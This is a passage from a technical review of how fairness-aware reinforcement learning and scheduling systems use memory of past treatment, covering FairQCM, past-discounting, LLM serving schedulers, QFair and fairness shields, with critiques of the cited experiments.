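The second experiment is a better test of memory. It adapts the lending model of Liu and colleagues to a bank with four possible borrowers, two in group A and two in group B. At each of 40 steps, each person applies for a loan with probability 0.9, and the bank picks one person to lend to. Each person's credit score is their probability of repaying, which starts at 0.5 in group A and 0.9 in group B. Repayment earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by 0.1, while a default costs the bank 1 and lowers the score by 0.1. Scores stay between 0.2 and 0.9.

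The fairness score at each step is the negative of the gap between the two groups' loan totals. The bank must also make a profit of at least 10%. Missing this target brings a penalty of 400 at the end, and lending to someone who didn't apply brings a penalty of 40.

If both groups always have an applicant, which is nearly true, the gaps add up as follows over the 40 steps.

| Lending rule | Expected sum of the gaps |
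|---|---|
| Alternate between the groups | 20 |
| Toss a coin each time | about 137 |
| Always lend to group B | 820 |

A bank that remembers which group is ahead can do about seven times as well as one that tosses a coin. The visible state includes the credit scores and the profit so far, which reflect some of the past but don't reliably show how many loans each group has had.

In this experiment, FairQCM used the Min memory and created up to ten counterfactual experiences per step, in which the same group led but its lead was up to five loans larger or smaller. It was compared with Full, Min and a recurrent network, again with ten training attempts each. Alamdari and colleagues report that FairQCM had the best fairness scores and that the recurrent network again beat some of the other agents. In an extension, they replaced the fixed changes in credit score with random ones, which averaged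 a rise of 0.05 after a repayment and a fall of 0.05 after a default. FairQCM still learned from fewer runs than the other agents.

All the agents met the profit target, but the target was easy to meet. At the starting scores, a loan to group A breaks even on average and a loan to group B earns 0.8, so a bank that lends equally to both can expect to earn 0.4 per loan. Even if both members of A fell to the lowest possible score, where a loan loses 0.6 on average, equal lending would still earn close to 10% as long as B's scores stayed near 0.9. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to balance loans under a mild profit requirement, but not what happens when lending fairly costs the bank a lot of money.

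The score also doesn't measure how the loans affect people. A bank that gave all of group A's loans to one person would get the same score as one that shared them between the group's two members. The harm that Liu and colleagues warned about can also still occur, because a borrower whose credit score has fallen below 0.5 will on average lose more from each further loan.

### Did FairQCM have an advantage in training?

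The agents did not train under the same settings, as the technical details in the paper's appendix show.

| Setting | Ready-made memories | Recurrent network | FairQCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shop: replay buffer | 400 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| Doughnut shop: batch size | 64 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Doughnut shop: learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Lending: replay buffer | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
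| Lending: batch size | 64 | 512 | 512 |
| Lending: learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

In the doughnut shop, FairQCM used a buffer 16 times as large as Full's and batches 32 times as large. Larger batches usually make training steadier, so part of FairQCM's lead may come from these settings rather than from the counterfactual experiences.

FairQCM's counterfactual experiences could explain why its batches and buffer are larger. It has 32 of them for every real experience, so a batch of 2,048 contains about 62 real experiences, almost the same as Full's 64. Its buffer of 6,400 covers about 194 steps, or two runs of the shop, while Full's buffer of 400 covers four runs. But we don't know how well Full would have done with batches of 2,048 and a buffer of 6,400 real experiences, which would have covered 64 runs. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of FairQCM's lead comes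 from the counterfactual experiences.

The small test with three customers and 12 doughnuts avoids the problem because learning with a table needs neither a buffer nor batches. Alamdari and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and the same exploration rule throughout. The agent acts at random on its first visit to a state, and the chance of a random action then shrinks by 5% with each visit until it reaches 20%. Full and FairQCM had the same memory and differed only in FairQCM's use of counterfactual experiences. Over ten runs of 100,000 steps each, FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learning agents and needed fewer steps to reach it.

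This is the strongest evidence for the method. Memory also matters more here than in the larger shop, though still not much. If customers are present as often as in the larger shop, picking at random among those at the counter gives an expected total of about 36.0, which is 6% below the 38.3 for a perfectly even split.

The small test doesn't show whether FairQCM benefits from counterfactual experiences in particular or just from making more updates. FairQCM makes up to nine updates per step, while Full makes one. With 3,640 augmented states and three actions, there are nearly 11,000 estimates to learn. In 100,000 steps, Full can update each estimate about nine times on average, while FairQCM can make up to 900,000 updates in total. Replaying old experiences, a common way to speed up Q-learning, also provides more updates. Testing a version of Full that replays eight real experiences at every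 step would show whether the counterfactual ones have any special value. They probably do, because they cover tallies that the agent has rarely or never reached, which replay can't do.

Whether it is fair to count only real steps depends on the use. Extra updates take a little computing time, but all of these experiments together took less than 24 hours on a four-core processor. When a real step may be a loan that somebody fails to repay or a shipment of vaccine that goes to the wrong place, a method that learns more from each step is valuable even if it needs 30 times as much computation. An agent that trains in a fast simulator gains less from such a method, because it can run the simulator for longer.

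The experiments also lack a comparison with other methods for learning fair policies, such as Fan and colleagues' algorithm, which keeps running totals too. Nagy, Chanchu and colleagues published a replication study, *Remembering to Be Fair Again*, in 2025.

### Designed and learned memories

A recurrent network is the main alternative to a hand-designed memory. The designer doesn't have to know in advance what matters about the past, and Alamdari and colleagues recommend it where designing a memory is difficult. It did respectably in their experiments, given that it had to learn that counting doughnuts or loans was useful.

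The network's 256 numbers have no fixed meaning, however, and the rule that updates them changes during training. The learner therefore can't substitute a different memory, such as one in which B has had two more doughnuts, and calculate the reward that would have followed. It has to encounter each kind of history to learn about it. A designed memory is also easier to inspect. An auditor can compare a tally with the shop's sales records, but would struggle to tell whether a recurrent network still held information about a customer.

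Designers can also build fairness into the agent's objective. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, do this for groups of agents that differ in attributes such as race or gender. They start from proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps, and subtract a penalty for unfairness from the objective. The penalty can measure demographic parity, for example, or counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's treatment would have been the same if their race or gender had been different. (The counterfactuals in FairQCM concern the agent's memory, not the people it serves.)

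A designer can use both a penalty and a memory, because the penalty changes what the agent aims for and the memory changes what information it has. If the penalty depends on how many loans each group has received, the agent may need a tally to choose which group to favour next.

But FairQCM's counterfactual experiences don't carry over directly to PPO. Q-learning can learn from experiences produced by any policy, while PPO learns from those that the latest version of its own policy has just produced. Counterfactual experiences don't qualify because they start from tallies the agent never had.

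## Should older decisions count for less?

Suppose a shop bakes one doughnut at every step, and Alice is the only customer for the first ten steps. Then Bob arrives, and both want every doughnut from then on. A server who remembers everyone's full total and always serves whoever has had less will give Bob the next ten doughnuts while Alice waits. If Alice had been alone for a thousand steps, she would wait for a thousand more.

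Whether Bob is owed those doughnuts depends on why he was missing. If the server had been turning him away at the door, ten in a row looks like reasonable compensation. If he has only just moved to town, Alice took nothing from him, and she is now losing out because she arrived first. The totals are 10 and 0 in both cases, so a server who looks only at the totals must treat every newcomer as someone who was neglected. A server with no memory would treat Bob as a newcomer even after repeatedly turning him away.

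### A memory that fades

The paper behind the earlier example of Alice, Bob and the cake proposes a middle course called past-discounting. Each person has a running score Z. At every step the agent multiplies the old score by a factor γ between 0 and 1, then adds the new benefit u:

Z ← γ·Z + u

This γ shrinks past benefits, whereas the discount factor in a return shrinks future ones. Pitis's historical discounting also applies to the past, but it discounts earlier generations' preferences. With γ = 1, the agent keeps full totals (perfect recall), and with γ = 0, it remembers only the latest step.

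With γ = 0.9, Alice's score after ten steps on her own is about 6.5 instead of 10. Once Bob arrives, her score shrinks while his grows, and he overtakes her after five doughnuts. The table shows how many doughnuts in a row Bob gets if the server always helps the person with the lower score.

| Steps Alice spent alone | Perfect recall | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 49 | 7 |
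| 1,000 | 1,000 | 69 | 7 |

The last two columns level off because a fading score has a ceiling. If nobody can gain more than u_max in one step, then

Z ≤ u_max · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = u_max / (1 − γ)

If each doughnut is worth 1, the discounted total can't exceed 10 with γ = 0.9 or 100 with γ = 0.99, while an undiscounted total can grow without limit.

A designer can choose γ by its half-life, the number of steps after which a benefit counts half as much:

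half-life = ln(1/2) / ln(γ)

The half-life is about 6.6 steps for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99. Rounded up to a whole step, it is also the longest a newcomer can keep the server busy. If Alice's score is at its ceiling when Bob arrives, his score catches up with hers when hers has fallen by half.

The paper also defines an effective window of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The name could mislead, because benefits older than the window still carry about 35% of the total weight when γ = 0.9. For the last m steps to carry at least 90% of the weight, γ must be at most 0.1^(1/m). With daily decisions and a 30-day month, that limit is about 0.926.

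### Bounded does not mean small

The main technical argument for past-discounting is that the agent's memory stays the same size however long the process runs. If the agent rounds each score to the nearest multiple of Δ, it needs roughly u_max / ((1 − γ)·Δ) levels per person, whereas with perfect recall the number of levels grows with the length of the run.

The fixed size can still be enormous. Suppose there are ten people, benefits are at most 1, γ = 0.99, and scores are rounded to the nearest tenth. Each person then has about 1,000 levels, which gives about 10³⁰ combinations, and any learner could visit only a tiny fraction of them.

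A fading score, like a discounted return, can take infinitely many values, so it must be rounded to fit in a finite memory. But rounding can stop the score from fading. If γ is 0.9 and the agent rounds to whole numbers, a score of 4 becomes 3.6, which rounds back to 4 every time. In general, rounding to the nearest multiple of Δ can make the score wrong by up to Δ / (2·(1 − γ)), which is 5 in this example, so slower fading requires finer rounding to keep the error small.

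The agent could instead track the average benefit per step, which never exceeds u_max, but it would also need a clock to count the steps, and that count grows without limit. The agent can't update an average without knowing how many steps it covers. If Alice's average is 0.5 and she receives 1, the new average is 0.67 after two earlier steps and 0.502 after 200.

New benefits also have less and less effect on a plain average. A fading average avoids both problems by replacing the clock with a second number, d, the total weight of all the steps so far. It starts at 0 and follows the rule d ← γ·d + 1, so it never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). The newest benefit's share of that weight settles at 1 − γ, or 10% if γ is 0.9. In practice the clock takes little memory, because a counter needs only 14 bits to reach 10,000.

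### The experiment

The paper tests past-discounting in a simulation with ten people and two indivisible goods per step. A good's value to each person changes at random from step to step, ranging from 0 to 1 for eight of the people and from 0.8 to 1 for the other two, the advantaged pair. An agent can get a high total value by giving everything to the advantaged pair.

At each step the agent sees what a good would be worth to each person, along with everyone's score, and chooses two people. Its reward is

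0.1 × (benefit from this step's goods) + 0.9 × (change in welfare)

where welfare is either the lowest score or the sum of the logarithms of the scores, a form of Nash welfare. The agents learned with PPO at its standard settings. They differed in their value of γ, which was 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 or 1. Runs of the simulation lasted between 100 and 10,000 steps, and each agent trained for one million steps in total. The researchers repeated every combination ten times and measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount.

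The agent without memory always favoured the advantaged pair. Perfect recall worked well in runs of up to 500 steps but less well in longer ones, and at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than having no memory. The agents with fading memories learned fair policies at every length. With γ = 0.999, the agent behaved much like the one with perfect recall in runs of up to 1,000 steps and did better in longer ones. The best γ depended on the welfare function. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but 0.99 was needed when welfare was defined as the lowest score.

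The researchers calculated the final inequality from everyone's undiscounted lifetime totals. This makes the result more impressive, because the agents that forgot the past still produced more equal totals than the agent that remembered everything.

That can happen because a stream of fair recent periods usually adds up to a fair whole. Suppose D is Alice's lead over Bob in fading scores. Her lead in full totals after T steps is then

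D(T) + (1 − γ) · [ D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T − 1) ]

If D is positive about as often as it is negative, the sum stays small. But a small lead that never reverses adds up. With γ = 0.99, a constant lead of 2 means Alice gets one extra doughnut every 50 steps, or 200 more than Bob after 10,000 steps.

### Why did perfect recall fail?

The paper concludes that past-discounting, which gives older decisions less weight, is necessary in practice for long runs. But its experiment shows only that perfect recall failed under one training method, and three features of that method could explain much of the failure.

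One is the fixed training budget of a million steps, which allows 10,000 runs of 100 steps but only 100 runs of 10,000 steps. An agent with perfect recall reaches the highest totals only near the end of a run, so in the longest setting it has at most 100 chances to learn what to do there. A fading score stays in the same range throughout, so every step gives the agent practice it can use later. This is a real advantage, but only in how fast the agent learns. According to the paper's appendix, some of the poor performers seemed to be catching up when training stopped, and perfect recall should succeed given enough time.

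Another is how the agent sees the totals. The researchers scaled them to roughly their expected range before giving them to the neural network. If ten people share 20,000 goods equally, each gets 2,000, so one extra good changes a scaled total by about 1/2,000. The network has to detect changes this small to tell who is behind.

Subtracting the lowest total from everyone's, as Alamdari and colleagues' Min memory does, would make the differences visible again. Under a fair policy, those differences stay small even when the totals are huge. If ten people take turns, nobody is ever more than one good ahead. When welfare is the lowest total, the differences are also all the agent needs to choose well and predict its reward. The paper did not test this memory, which would have been the obvious comparison.

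The paper uses a theorem from control theory to argue that no such alternative exists. Suppose the memory follows the rule Z ← A·Z + u, where Z and u now list everyone's scores and benefits and A is a fixed matrix. The scores then stay bounded for every possible sequence of bounded benefits only if the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. For perfect recall it is exactly 1. The paper infers that any long-term memory for fairness must meet this condition. But "every possible sequence" includes those in which one person gets everything. A fair agent would not produce these, because it uses the memory to help whoever is behind, which keeps the differences small.

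The third feature is the reward, and it affects only the Nash version. The logarithm of a large total hardly changes when someone receives one more good, so the fairness part of the reward shrinks as the totals grow, while the efficiency part does not. Suppose a good is worth 0.9 to an advantaged person and 0.5 to someone who has received a quarter as much. The table shows the reward for each choice early and late in a long run with perfect recall.

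| Totals so far | Reward for helping the advantaged person | Reward for helping the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 and 500 | 0.090 | 0.051 |

The inequality is the same in both rows, but in the second the agent gets more reward by making it worse. An agent with perfect recall that ends up favouring the advantaged pair in a long run may therefore be doing what it is rewarded for. With γ = 0.9 this doesn't happen, because the ten scores can't average more than 2. The appendix describes a similar weakness for averages but doesn't mention it for logarithms of totals.

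Perfect recall also failed in the version that rewards the lowest total, which doesn't have this problem. So long runs do make full totals harder to learn from. To learn whether fading is the best solution or just one that works, we would need a comparison with differences, longer training and a reward whose balance stays constant.

### Old wrongs

The paper also defends past-discounting on psychological grounds, saying that people give less weight to distant events when they judge fairness. The research it cites is mostly about other things. For example, one set of experiments found that people are more willing to forgive someone who has wronged them when the offence is, or feels, further in the past, but those experiments didn't involve dividing up goods.

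Another of its sources, *Close or Distant Past?* (Li, Leidner and colleagues, 2020), reports a study in which 258 Serbs and 219 Bosniaks read about a military operation that killed more than 3,000 civilians, then marked on a line how distant it felt. Both sides committed violence in the Bosnian War of the 1990s, but historians regard Serbs as the main perpetrators and Bosniaks as the main victims. Serbs who felt more distance tended to support justice less and have less empathy for Bosniaks, while Bosniaks who felt more distance tended to be more conciliatory. Bosniaks also felt that the war was closer in time than Serbs did.

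If these findings apply to allocation at all, they count against using one γ for everybody. A harm seems to become distant sooner for those who did it than for those who suffered it, so a designer who picks a single rate has to favor one group's view over the other's. Li and colleagues also found that people who glorified their own group were more inclined to see its wrongdoing as long past. Even if victims tend to forgive with time, it doesn't follow that a program may discount old harms on their behalf.

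The main moral objection is that a fading memory erases past unfairness that nobody has made up for. Suppose a lender shut out a group for years and then began to treat everyone equally. If the record fades by 1% a month, less than a tenth of the group's recorded shortfall remains after 20 years, although the lender has made up for none of it. Delay also helps whoever is ahead. With γ = 0.9, a recorded lead of ten doughnuts shrinks to less than one after 22 steps in which nobody gets anything. A designer could prevent this effect of delay by fading the scores only when the agent hands something out, but the record of an old shortfall would still fade while the agent treated everyone equally.

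A defender of past-discounting can reply that serious wrongs should be recorded separately from the running score. A lender can record what it owes as a debt that shrinks only when it pays, and let ordinary differences fade. This also distinguishes the two Bobs, since the one who was turned away would have a debt recorded in his favor and the newcomer wouldn't. Someone has to decide which shortfalls are wrongs, but any rule for weighing the past involves that choice, including perfect recall, which counts every shortfall, and past-discounting, which eventually counts none.

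Fading also makes more sense for some goods than for others. A meal does little for someone the next day, so the memory of meals can be short. A mortgage that a bank refused 20 years ago may still affect what a family owns, so the harm would fade from the score even though it continued. If the benefits of a good wear off at a steady rate, that rate is a natural choice for γ, and the score then measures roughly how much of the benefit each person still has.

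### Looking back over a fixed window

Another way to limit the influence of older decisions is to count all decisions within a recent window equally and ignore earlier ones. Cimpean and colleagues do this in FAReL, partly to save computation. Some of their measures compare every pair of people in the history, and a window of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs.

A window of ten steps treats a latecomer much as γ = 0.9 does. Bob gets five doughnuts in a row, whether Alice was alone for ten steps or a thousand. But each doughnut counts in full for ten steps and then not at all. The agent also has to store the order of the last ten recipients to know whose doughnut drops out of the window next, while a fading score needs only one number per person.

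Cimpean and colleagues warn that fairness over one window does not guarantee fairness over a shorter or longer one. For example, the vaccine schedule AABB is even over four months but completely uneven over either half, and small gaps in short windows add up if the same person is always ahead. They add that a very long window can lead an agent to give more weight to the many old decisions than to recent ones when it chooses its next action.

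Cimpean and colleagues trained agents with windows of several sizes on two simulated tasks. In the hiring task, where the agent built a team of 100 employees, window size made little difference to fairness between men and women, but longer windows let the agent treat similar applicants more alike without losing as much performance. In the fraud task, where the agent chose which card payments to check, window size mattered much more, and longer windows improved fairness between customers from two continents. They suggest that a longer window gives the agent time to correct earlier unfairness. Part of the improvement may be statistical, though, because rates calculated over more decisions fluctuate less.

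Their framework can also adjust the length of the history as it runs. It gives older decisions less weight and drops them once they have made almost no difference to the fairness score for a set number of steps in a row. In the hiring task, discount factors of 0.95 and 1 gave similar results, while 0.9 produced some policies that treated similar people less alike. No length of history removed the conflicts between goals, such as between catching fraud and treating similar payments alike.

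### When a client comes back

Companies that run large language models constantly face the latecomer problem because their clients come and go. Clients share processors, so if a company serves requests in order of arrival, one client can crowd out the rest by sending thousands. To prevent this, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed the Virtual Token Counter in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*. This scheduler keeps a counter for each client and, in the main tests, adds 1 for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads and 2 for every token it writes. Whenever there is room for another request, the scheduler picks one from the waiting client with the lowest counter.

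Counters alone would give the scheduler perfect recall, and a client that had been away for a week could take over the system when it returned. The scheduler therefore raises a returning client's counter to the lowest counter among the clients already waiting. If Alice is waiting with a counter of 10,000 and Bob comes back with 2,000, his counter rises to 10,000, and they share the system equally from then on.

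The rule never lowers a counter. If Bob comes back with a count of 12,000, he keeps it, and Alice goes first until she has caught up. So a client loses unused credit by leaving but can't escape a debt that way. The scheduler doesn't reset the counters even after the whole system has been idle, because that would erase these debts.

Sheng and colleagues tested the Virtual Token Counter with and without this adjustment. For five minutes, one client sent a modest number of requests in alternate minutes while another sent more than the system could handle. For the next five minutes, both sent more than their share. The Virtual Token Counter served them equally in this second period. The version without the adjustment favoured the first client, because it was still making up for the minutes when that client had sent no requests.

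They also replayed requests from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, and treated each of 27 models as a client. The largest difference in service was about 368 with the adjustment and 750 without it, and the system processed requests equally fast in both cases. Catching up counts as unfairness under this measure, so the result can't show that catching up is wrong.

The argument for erasing the credit is that processor time can't be saved. If Bob sends nothing for an hour, his share of that hour is lost unless somebody else uses it, which does him no harm. Letting him save the credit would also let him flood the system later and delay everyone else. The argument fails if he stayed away because the service was too slow to be worth using, and the scheduler can't distinguish that case from one in which he was asleep.

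The counters are also a working example of large totals with small differences. Each one can grow for ever, but Sheng and colleagues proved that the counters of waiting clients never differ by more than

max( w_in · L, w_out · M )

Here w_in and w_out are the weights for tokens read and written, L is the longest input allowed, and M is the number of tokens that fit into the system's memory at once. In the paper's main tests, the limit was 20,000, about as much as 26 typical requests use, and it stayed the same however long the system ran. The scheduler keeps within this limit without making older decisions count for less.

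Later schedulers mostly change what the counter measures. *Equinox* (2025) notes that equal numbers of tokens can require very different amounts of computing, and it keeps one counter for the user's experience and another for resources. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) considers which requests can reuse earlier computation, and processes up to 2.87 times as much as the Virtual Token Counter. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) limits how long clients wait for each token if they keep to their share.

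AI agents make it harder to say where the relevant history begins and ends. An agent may call a language model hundreds of times during one task, but its user cares when the whole task finishes. *Justitia* (2025) argues that holding every agent to its fair share at each moment can delay that finish. If two tasks each need the whole system for 10 minutes, equal sharing finishes both after 20 minutes, while running them in turn finishes one after 10 minutes and the other still after 20.

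Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, track service over an agent's whole task. Their scheduler, Duru, divides the service an agent has been entitled to so far by the service it has received. Suppose two agents share one processor and both have had a request running or waiting for 60 seconds. Each was entitled to half of that time, or 30 seconds. If one has received only 20 seconds, its ratio is 1.5, and Duru gives it priority over agents with lower ratios.

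Time counts only while the agent has a request running or waiting. If it spends ten minutes testing code without calling the model, it builds up no credit, but it keeps its claim for earlier delays in the same task. The record covers what each agent asked for as well as what it received, so it can distinguish the two Bobs, which neither full totals nor fading scores can do. In tests with three language models, Duru reduced the slowdown of the worst-treated 1% of agents by 44% on average, while the system handled between 92% and 127% as much work as the best existing alternative.

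## Can a record of past treatment be added to a system that is already trained?

Alamdari and colleagues gave their agents a memory before training, but many systems already in use have none. A typical policy takes only the current state as input, and its developers trained it to maximize total reward. If a regulator later asks for fairness, the operator can retrain the policy, but that is expensive, and a company whose policy serves many clients might have to retrain it for each one. A cheaper option is to leave the policy unchanged, keep a separate record of past treatment, and use that record to adjust the policy's actions.

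### Changing the odds

Siddique and colleagues take this approach in their 2026 paper on steering existing policies. They add a second neural network, QFair, which estimates how much each available action would contribute to the Gini welfare of everyone's totals. It works as follows:

1. The designer freezes the policy and runs it, recording the reward to each stakeholder at every step. About one action in ten is random, because a policy that nearly always does the same thing gives QFair little to learn from.
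2. For every recorded step, the designer works out the running totals and how much the step changed the welfare of those totals.
3. QFair learns from these records. Its input is the state and the running totals. Its output, Q, estimates the welfare still to be gained if the agent takes a given action and then behaves as it did in the recorded runs.
4. In use, the system keeps the running totals up to date and reweights the policy's probabilities at each step.

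If R is the list of running totals, the new probability of action *a* is

π′(a | s, R) = π(a | s) · exp( λ · Q(s, R, a) ) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same product over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number λ sets the strength of the correction, and λ = 0 leaves the policy as it was. QFair needs the totals because the action that adds most to welfare can depend on what people have already received.

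Suppose only one doughnut is left, and a policy gives it to A with probability 90% and to B with probability 10%. With Gini weights of 2/3 for the lower total and 1/3 for the higher, the doughnut adds 2/3 to welfare if the person who is behind gets it and 1/3 if the person who is ahead does. The table shows B's chance of getting it.

| Totals for A and B | λ = 0 | λ = 3 | λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
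| 10 and 2 | 10% | 23% | 86% |
| 2 and 10 | 10% | 4% | 0.2% |

If the original policy never gave B anything, B's chance would stay at zero for any λ, because the formula only multiplies existing probabilities.

Siddique and colleagues rescale QFair's estimates at each step to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the actions. With two actions, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close their original estimates were. So when two actions are almost equally fair, a tiny error in the estimates can affect the policy as much as a real difference would.

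The method also requires measuring each stakeholder's reward separately while the system is running, so an operator who records only the total cannot use it. The designer also has to train QFair, which had three layers of 256 units and 500,000 training steps, compared with two layers of 128 units and a million steps for the main policies. A new welfare function requires a new QFair, although the designer can reuse the recorded runs.

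### Who gained from the correction?

Siddique and colleagues tested QFair on three simulated tasks: managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resource in a maze of four rooms, and harvesting four crops that regrow at different rates. The "stakeholders" were the species, resources and crops. They compared policies trained for total reward, the same policies with QFair added, and policies trained for Gini welfare from the start. The table shows the results for policies trained with PPO.

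| Task and policy | Total reward | Worst-off stakeholder | Best-off stakeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, original | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Crops, with QFair | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Crops, trained for welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| Four rooms, original | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| Four rooms, with QFair | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| Four rooms, trained for welfare | 280 | 57 | 146 |

QFair spread rewards more evenly, but the worst-off stakeholder got almost nothing. In the four rooms, the gain went to the resource in the middle, which rose from about 27 to 88. The same happened with the two other learning algorithms in the paper, where the worst-off stakeholder never averaged more than 0.33 in either task with QFair. The Gini function still goes up in such cases because it gives some weight to everyone.

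One likely reason is that QFair assumes the agent will return to its original policy after the next action. If a neglected crop is ten moves away and the original policy would turn back after the first move, QFair gives that move almost no value.

Training for welfare from the start was not reliable either. It worked well with PPO, but with another algorithm, A2C, the policy got nearly all of its reward from one crop. QFair did best in the task with only two stakeholders, otters and abalone. In that task, the adjusted policies had the lowest inequality of all the methods and the highest numbers for the scarcer species, while their total reward remained competitive.

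The change in total reward ranged from a loss of 4% to a gain of 21% across the two tasks with published figures. The gains suggest that the original policies were not well trained, since a policy that already maximises total reward can't be improved on that measure. The experiments therefore don't show how much fairness would reduce the total reward of a well-trained system. They also don't include a version of QFair without the running totals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the record and how much from adding a second network that takes welfare into account.

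### Overriding decisions

QFair makes fair actions more likely, but a company that has to meet a legal limit every quarter may want a guarantee. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) offers one for yes-or-no decisions about members of two groups. A shield is a program that checks each recommendation of a trained classifier and can overrule it. Its inputs are the applicant's group, the recommendation and the penalty for changing it, and it can be used without knowledge of how the classifier works.

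Suppose the acceptance rates for groups A and B must be within 20 percentage points of each other after ten applicants. After nine, A has four acceptances out of five and B has two out of four. The tenth applicant is from B. Accepting this person would bring B to three out of five, 20 points behind A. Rejecting them would leave B 40 points behind, so the shield accepts them whatever the classifier recommends.

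To handle earlier decisions, the designer works backwards from the end of the period. A finished period has a cost of zero if it meets the limit and an infinite cost if it doesn't. At each earlier point, the expected cost is an average over the possible next applicants, assuming that the shield either follows the recommendation or changes it at a cost, whichever gives the lower expected total. For demographic parity, the only history needed is the number of applicants and acceptances in each of the two groups. With 100 applicants, the calculation took about a second.

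The shield then meets the limit in every run, not just on average. Wrong guesses about who will apply can make it change more decisions than necessary, but the limit still holds. In tests on four standard datasets, classifiers without a shield broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equality of opportunity, while classifiers with a shield never broke it.

With a limit of 10 points, enforcing demographic parity lowered accuracy by between 0 and about 9 percentage points, and enforcing equality of opportunity lowered it by between 2 and 60. A loss of 60 points would leave even a perfect classifier less accurate than a coin toss. A guarantee can also force strange behaviour. If the limit is very tight and everyone so far has come from A, a single late applicant from B will give B an acceptance rate of either 0% or 100%, so the shield must already have accepted all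 of A's applicants or rejected them all to be sure of staying within the limit.

### From one period to many

A shield can meet the limit in each period and still exceed it overall, as with the bank that approved equal shares of two groups each year. With 100 applicants in each of two periods, the gap can be zero in both periods and 98 percentage points overall if nearly all of one group applies in the period when the shield rejects everyone.

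Cano and colleagues tried three ways of dealing with this:

- A restarting shield forgets the counts after each period. It guarantees overall fairness only if the two groups have equal numbers of applicants in every period.
- A banded shield keeps each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band, such as 45% to 55%, in every period. The overall rates must then lie in the band too, but for a band 10 points wide the guarantee requires at least ten applicants from each group per period.
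- A full-history shield keeps the counts and makes a new plan at the start of each period.

The full-history shield also needs enough applicants. If group A has had only two applicants, one of them accepted, the next decision will move A's rate from 50% to either 33% or 67%, and both may be too far from B's rate. With a limit of 10 points and equal rates so far, 20 past applicants from each group are enough to guarantee the next period.

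The table gives the results for demographic parity over ten periods of 50 decisions. The accuracy figures are for a limit of 10 points.

| Shield | Runs that met the limit | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting | 96% | 2.0 to 8.5 |
| Banded | 83% | 6.0 to 11.9 |
| Full-history | 100% | 0.5 to 2.1 |

The full-history shield was fairer than the restarting shield and changed the classifier's results less. Because the two differ mainly in whether they keep a record of earlier periods, this is good evidence that a record helps an existing system. For equality of opportunity, both shields met the limit in every run, and the full-history shield again lost less accuracy, although its guarantee applied in only half of the cases.

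However, part of its advantage comes from how it measures fairness. Suppose 225 people from each group have applied over nine periods, with equal numbers accepted. In the tenth period, 25 more apply from each group. The shield could let the classifier accept all 25 from A and reject all 25 from B, because the overall gap in acceptance rates would be 25/250, exactly 10 points. A long record of equal treatment can therefore permit a very unequal period, which a restarting shield would have prevented.

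### A gentler shield

A shield that acts only when the limit is in danger tends to leave the system close to the limit. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, instead make intervention more likely as the imbalance grows. Suppose two companies have bid equally for advertising space, so each should get half of it. When company A's share so far, μ, is above half, the shield might replace the next advertisement from A with probability

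4 · (μ − 0.5)²

This is 4% when A has had 60% of the space and 64% when A has had 90%.

The shield has to be strong enough to correct the system's bias. If the underlying system picks A 65% of the time, A's share settles at about 61.5% with this shield. To keep A's share at half, the shield would have to replace 23% of A's advertisements, or 15% of all decisions. No shield could do it with fewer changes, because the share has to drop from 65% to 50%.

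With the right strength, A's share converges to the target with probability 1, provided that the underlying bias stays constant. In the short run, the share can still fall outside the tolerated range. The chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of decisions, but the proven bound on it is loose. For a range of 10 points either side of the target, the bound takes about 11,800 decisions to fall below 5%. The designer can calculate the exact risk for the early steps, and in simulations violations soon became rare.

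Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner also compared their shield with the earlier ones on decisions about two groups. All the shields had to keep the gap in acceptance rates within 15 percentage points, and the new one also had a long-run target of 7.5 points. The results are averages over 18 combinations of dataset and classifier.

| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Gap at the end | Decisions changed out of 500 |
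|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4.3 points | 2.6 points | 25 |
| Restarting | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 24 |
| Full-history | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 6 |

Cutting the final gap from 7.2 to 2.6 points therefore required changing four times as many decisions. Each change affects a particular person, who may be turned down to correct an imbalance they did not cause. The basic versions of all these shields also assume that decisions don't affect who applies later or how qualified those applicants are. A shield could enforce equal lending rates perfectly and still cause the harm Liu and colleagues described.

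### Looking for unfair runs

An operator who doesn't know whether a trained system needs correcting can test it first. Running it at random may miss rare failures, so Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for them. They test teams of agents that learned to maximise the team's total reward, and ask whether each agent gets a similar share. Their measure is Jain's index:

(sum of the rewards)² / (number of agents × sum of the squared rewards)

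The index equals 1 when all agents get the same reward. For three agents, it is 0.73 if their rewards are 10, 10 and 1, and 1/3 if one agent gets everything. A run counts as a failure if its index is at or below a chosen threshold.

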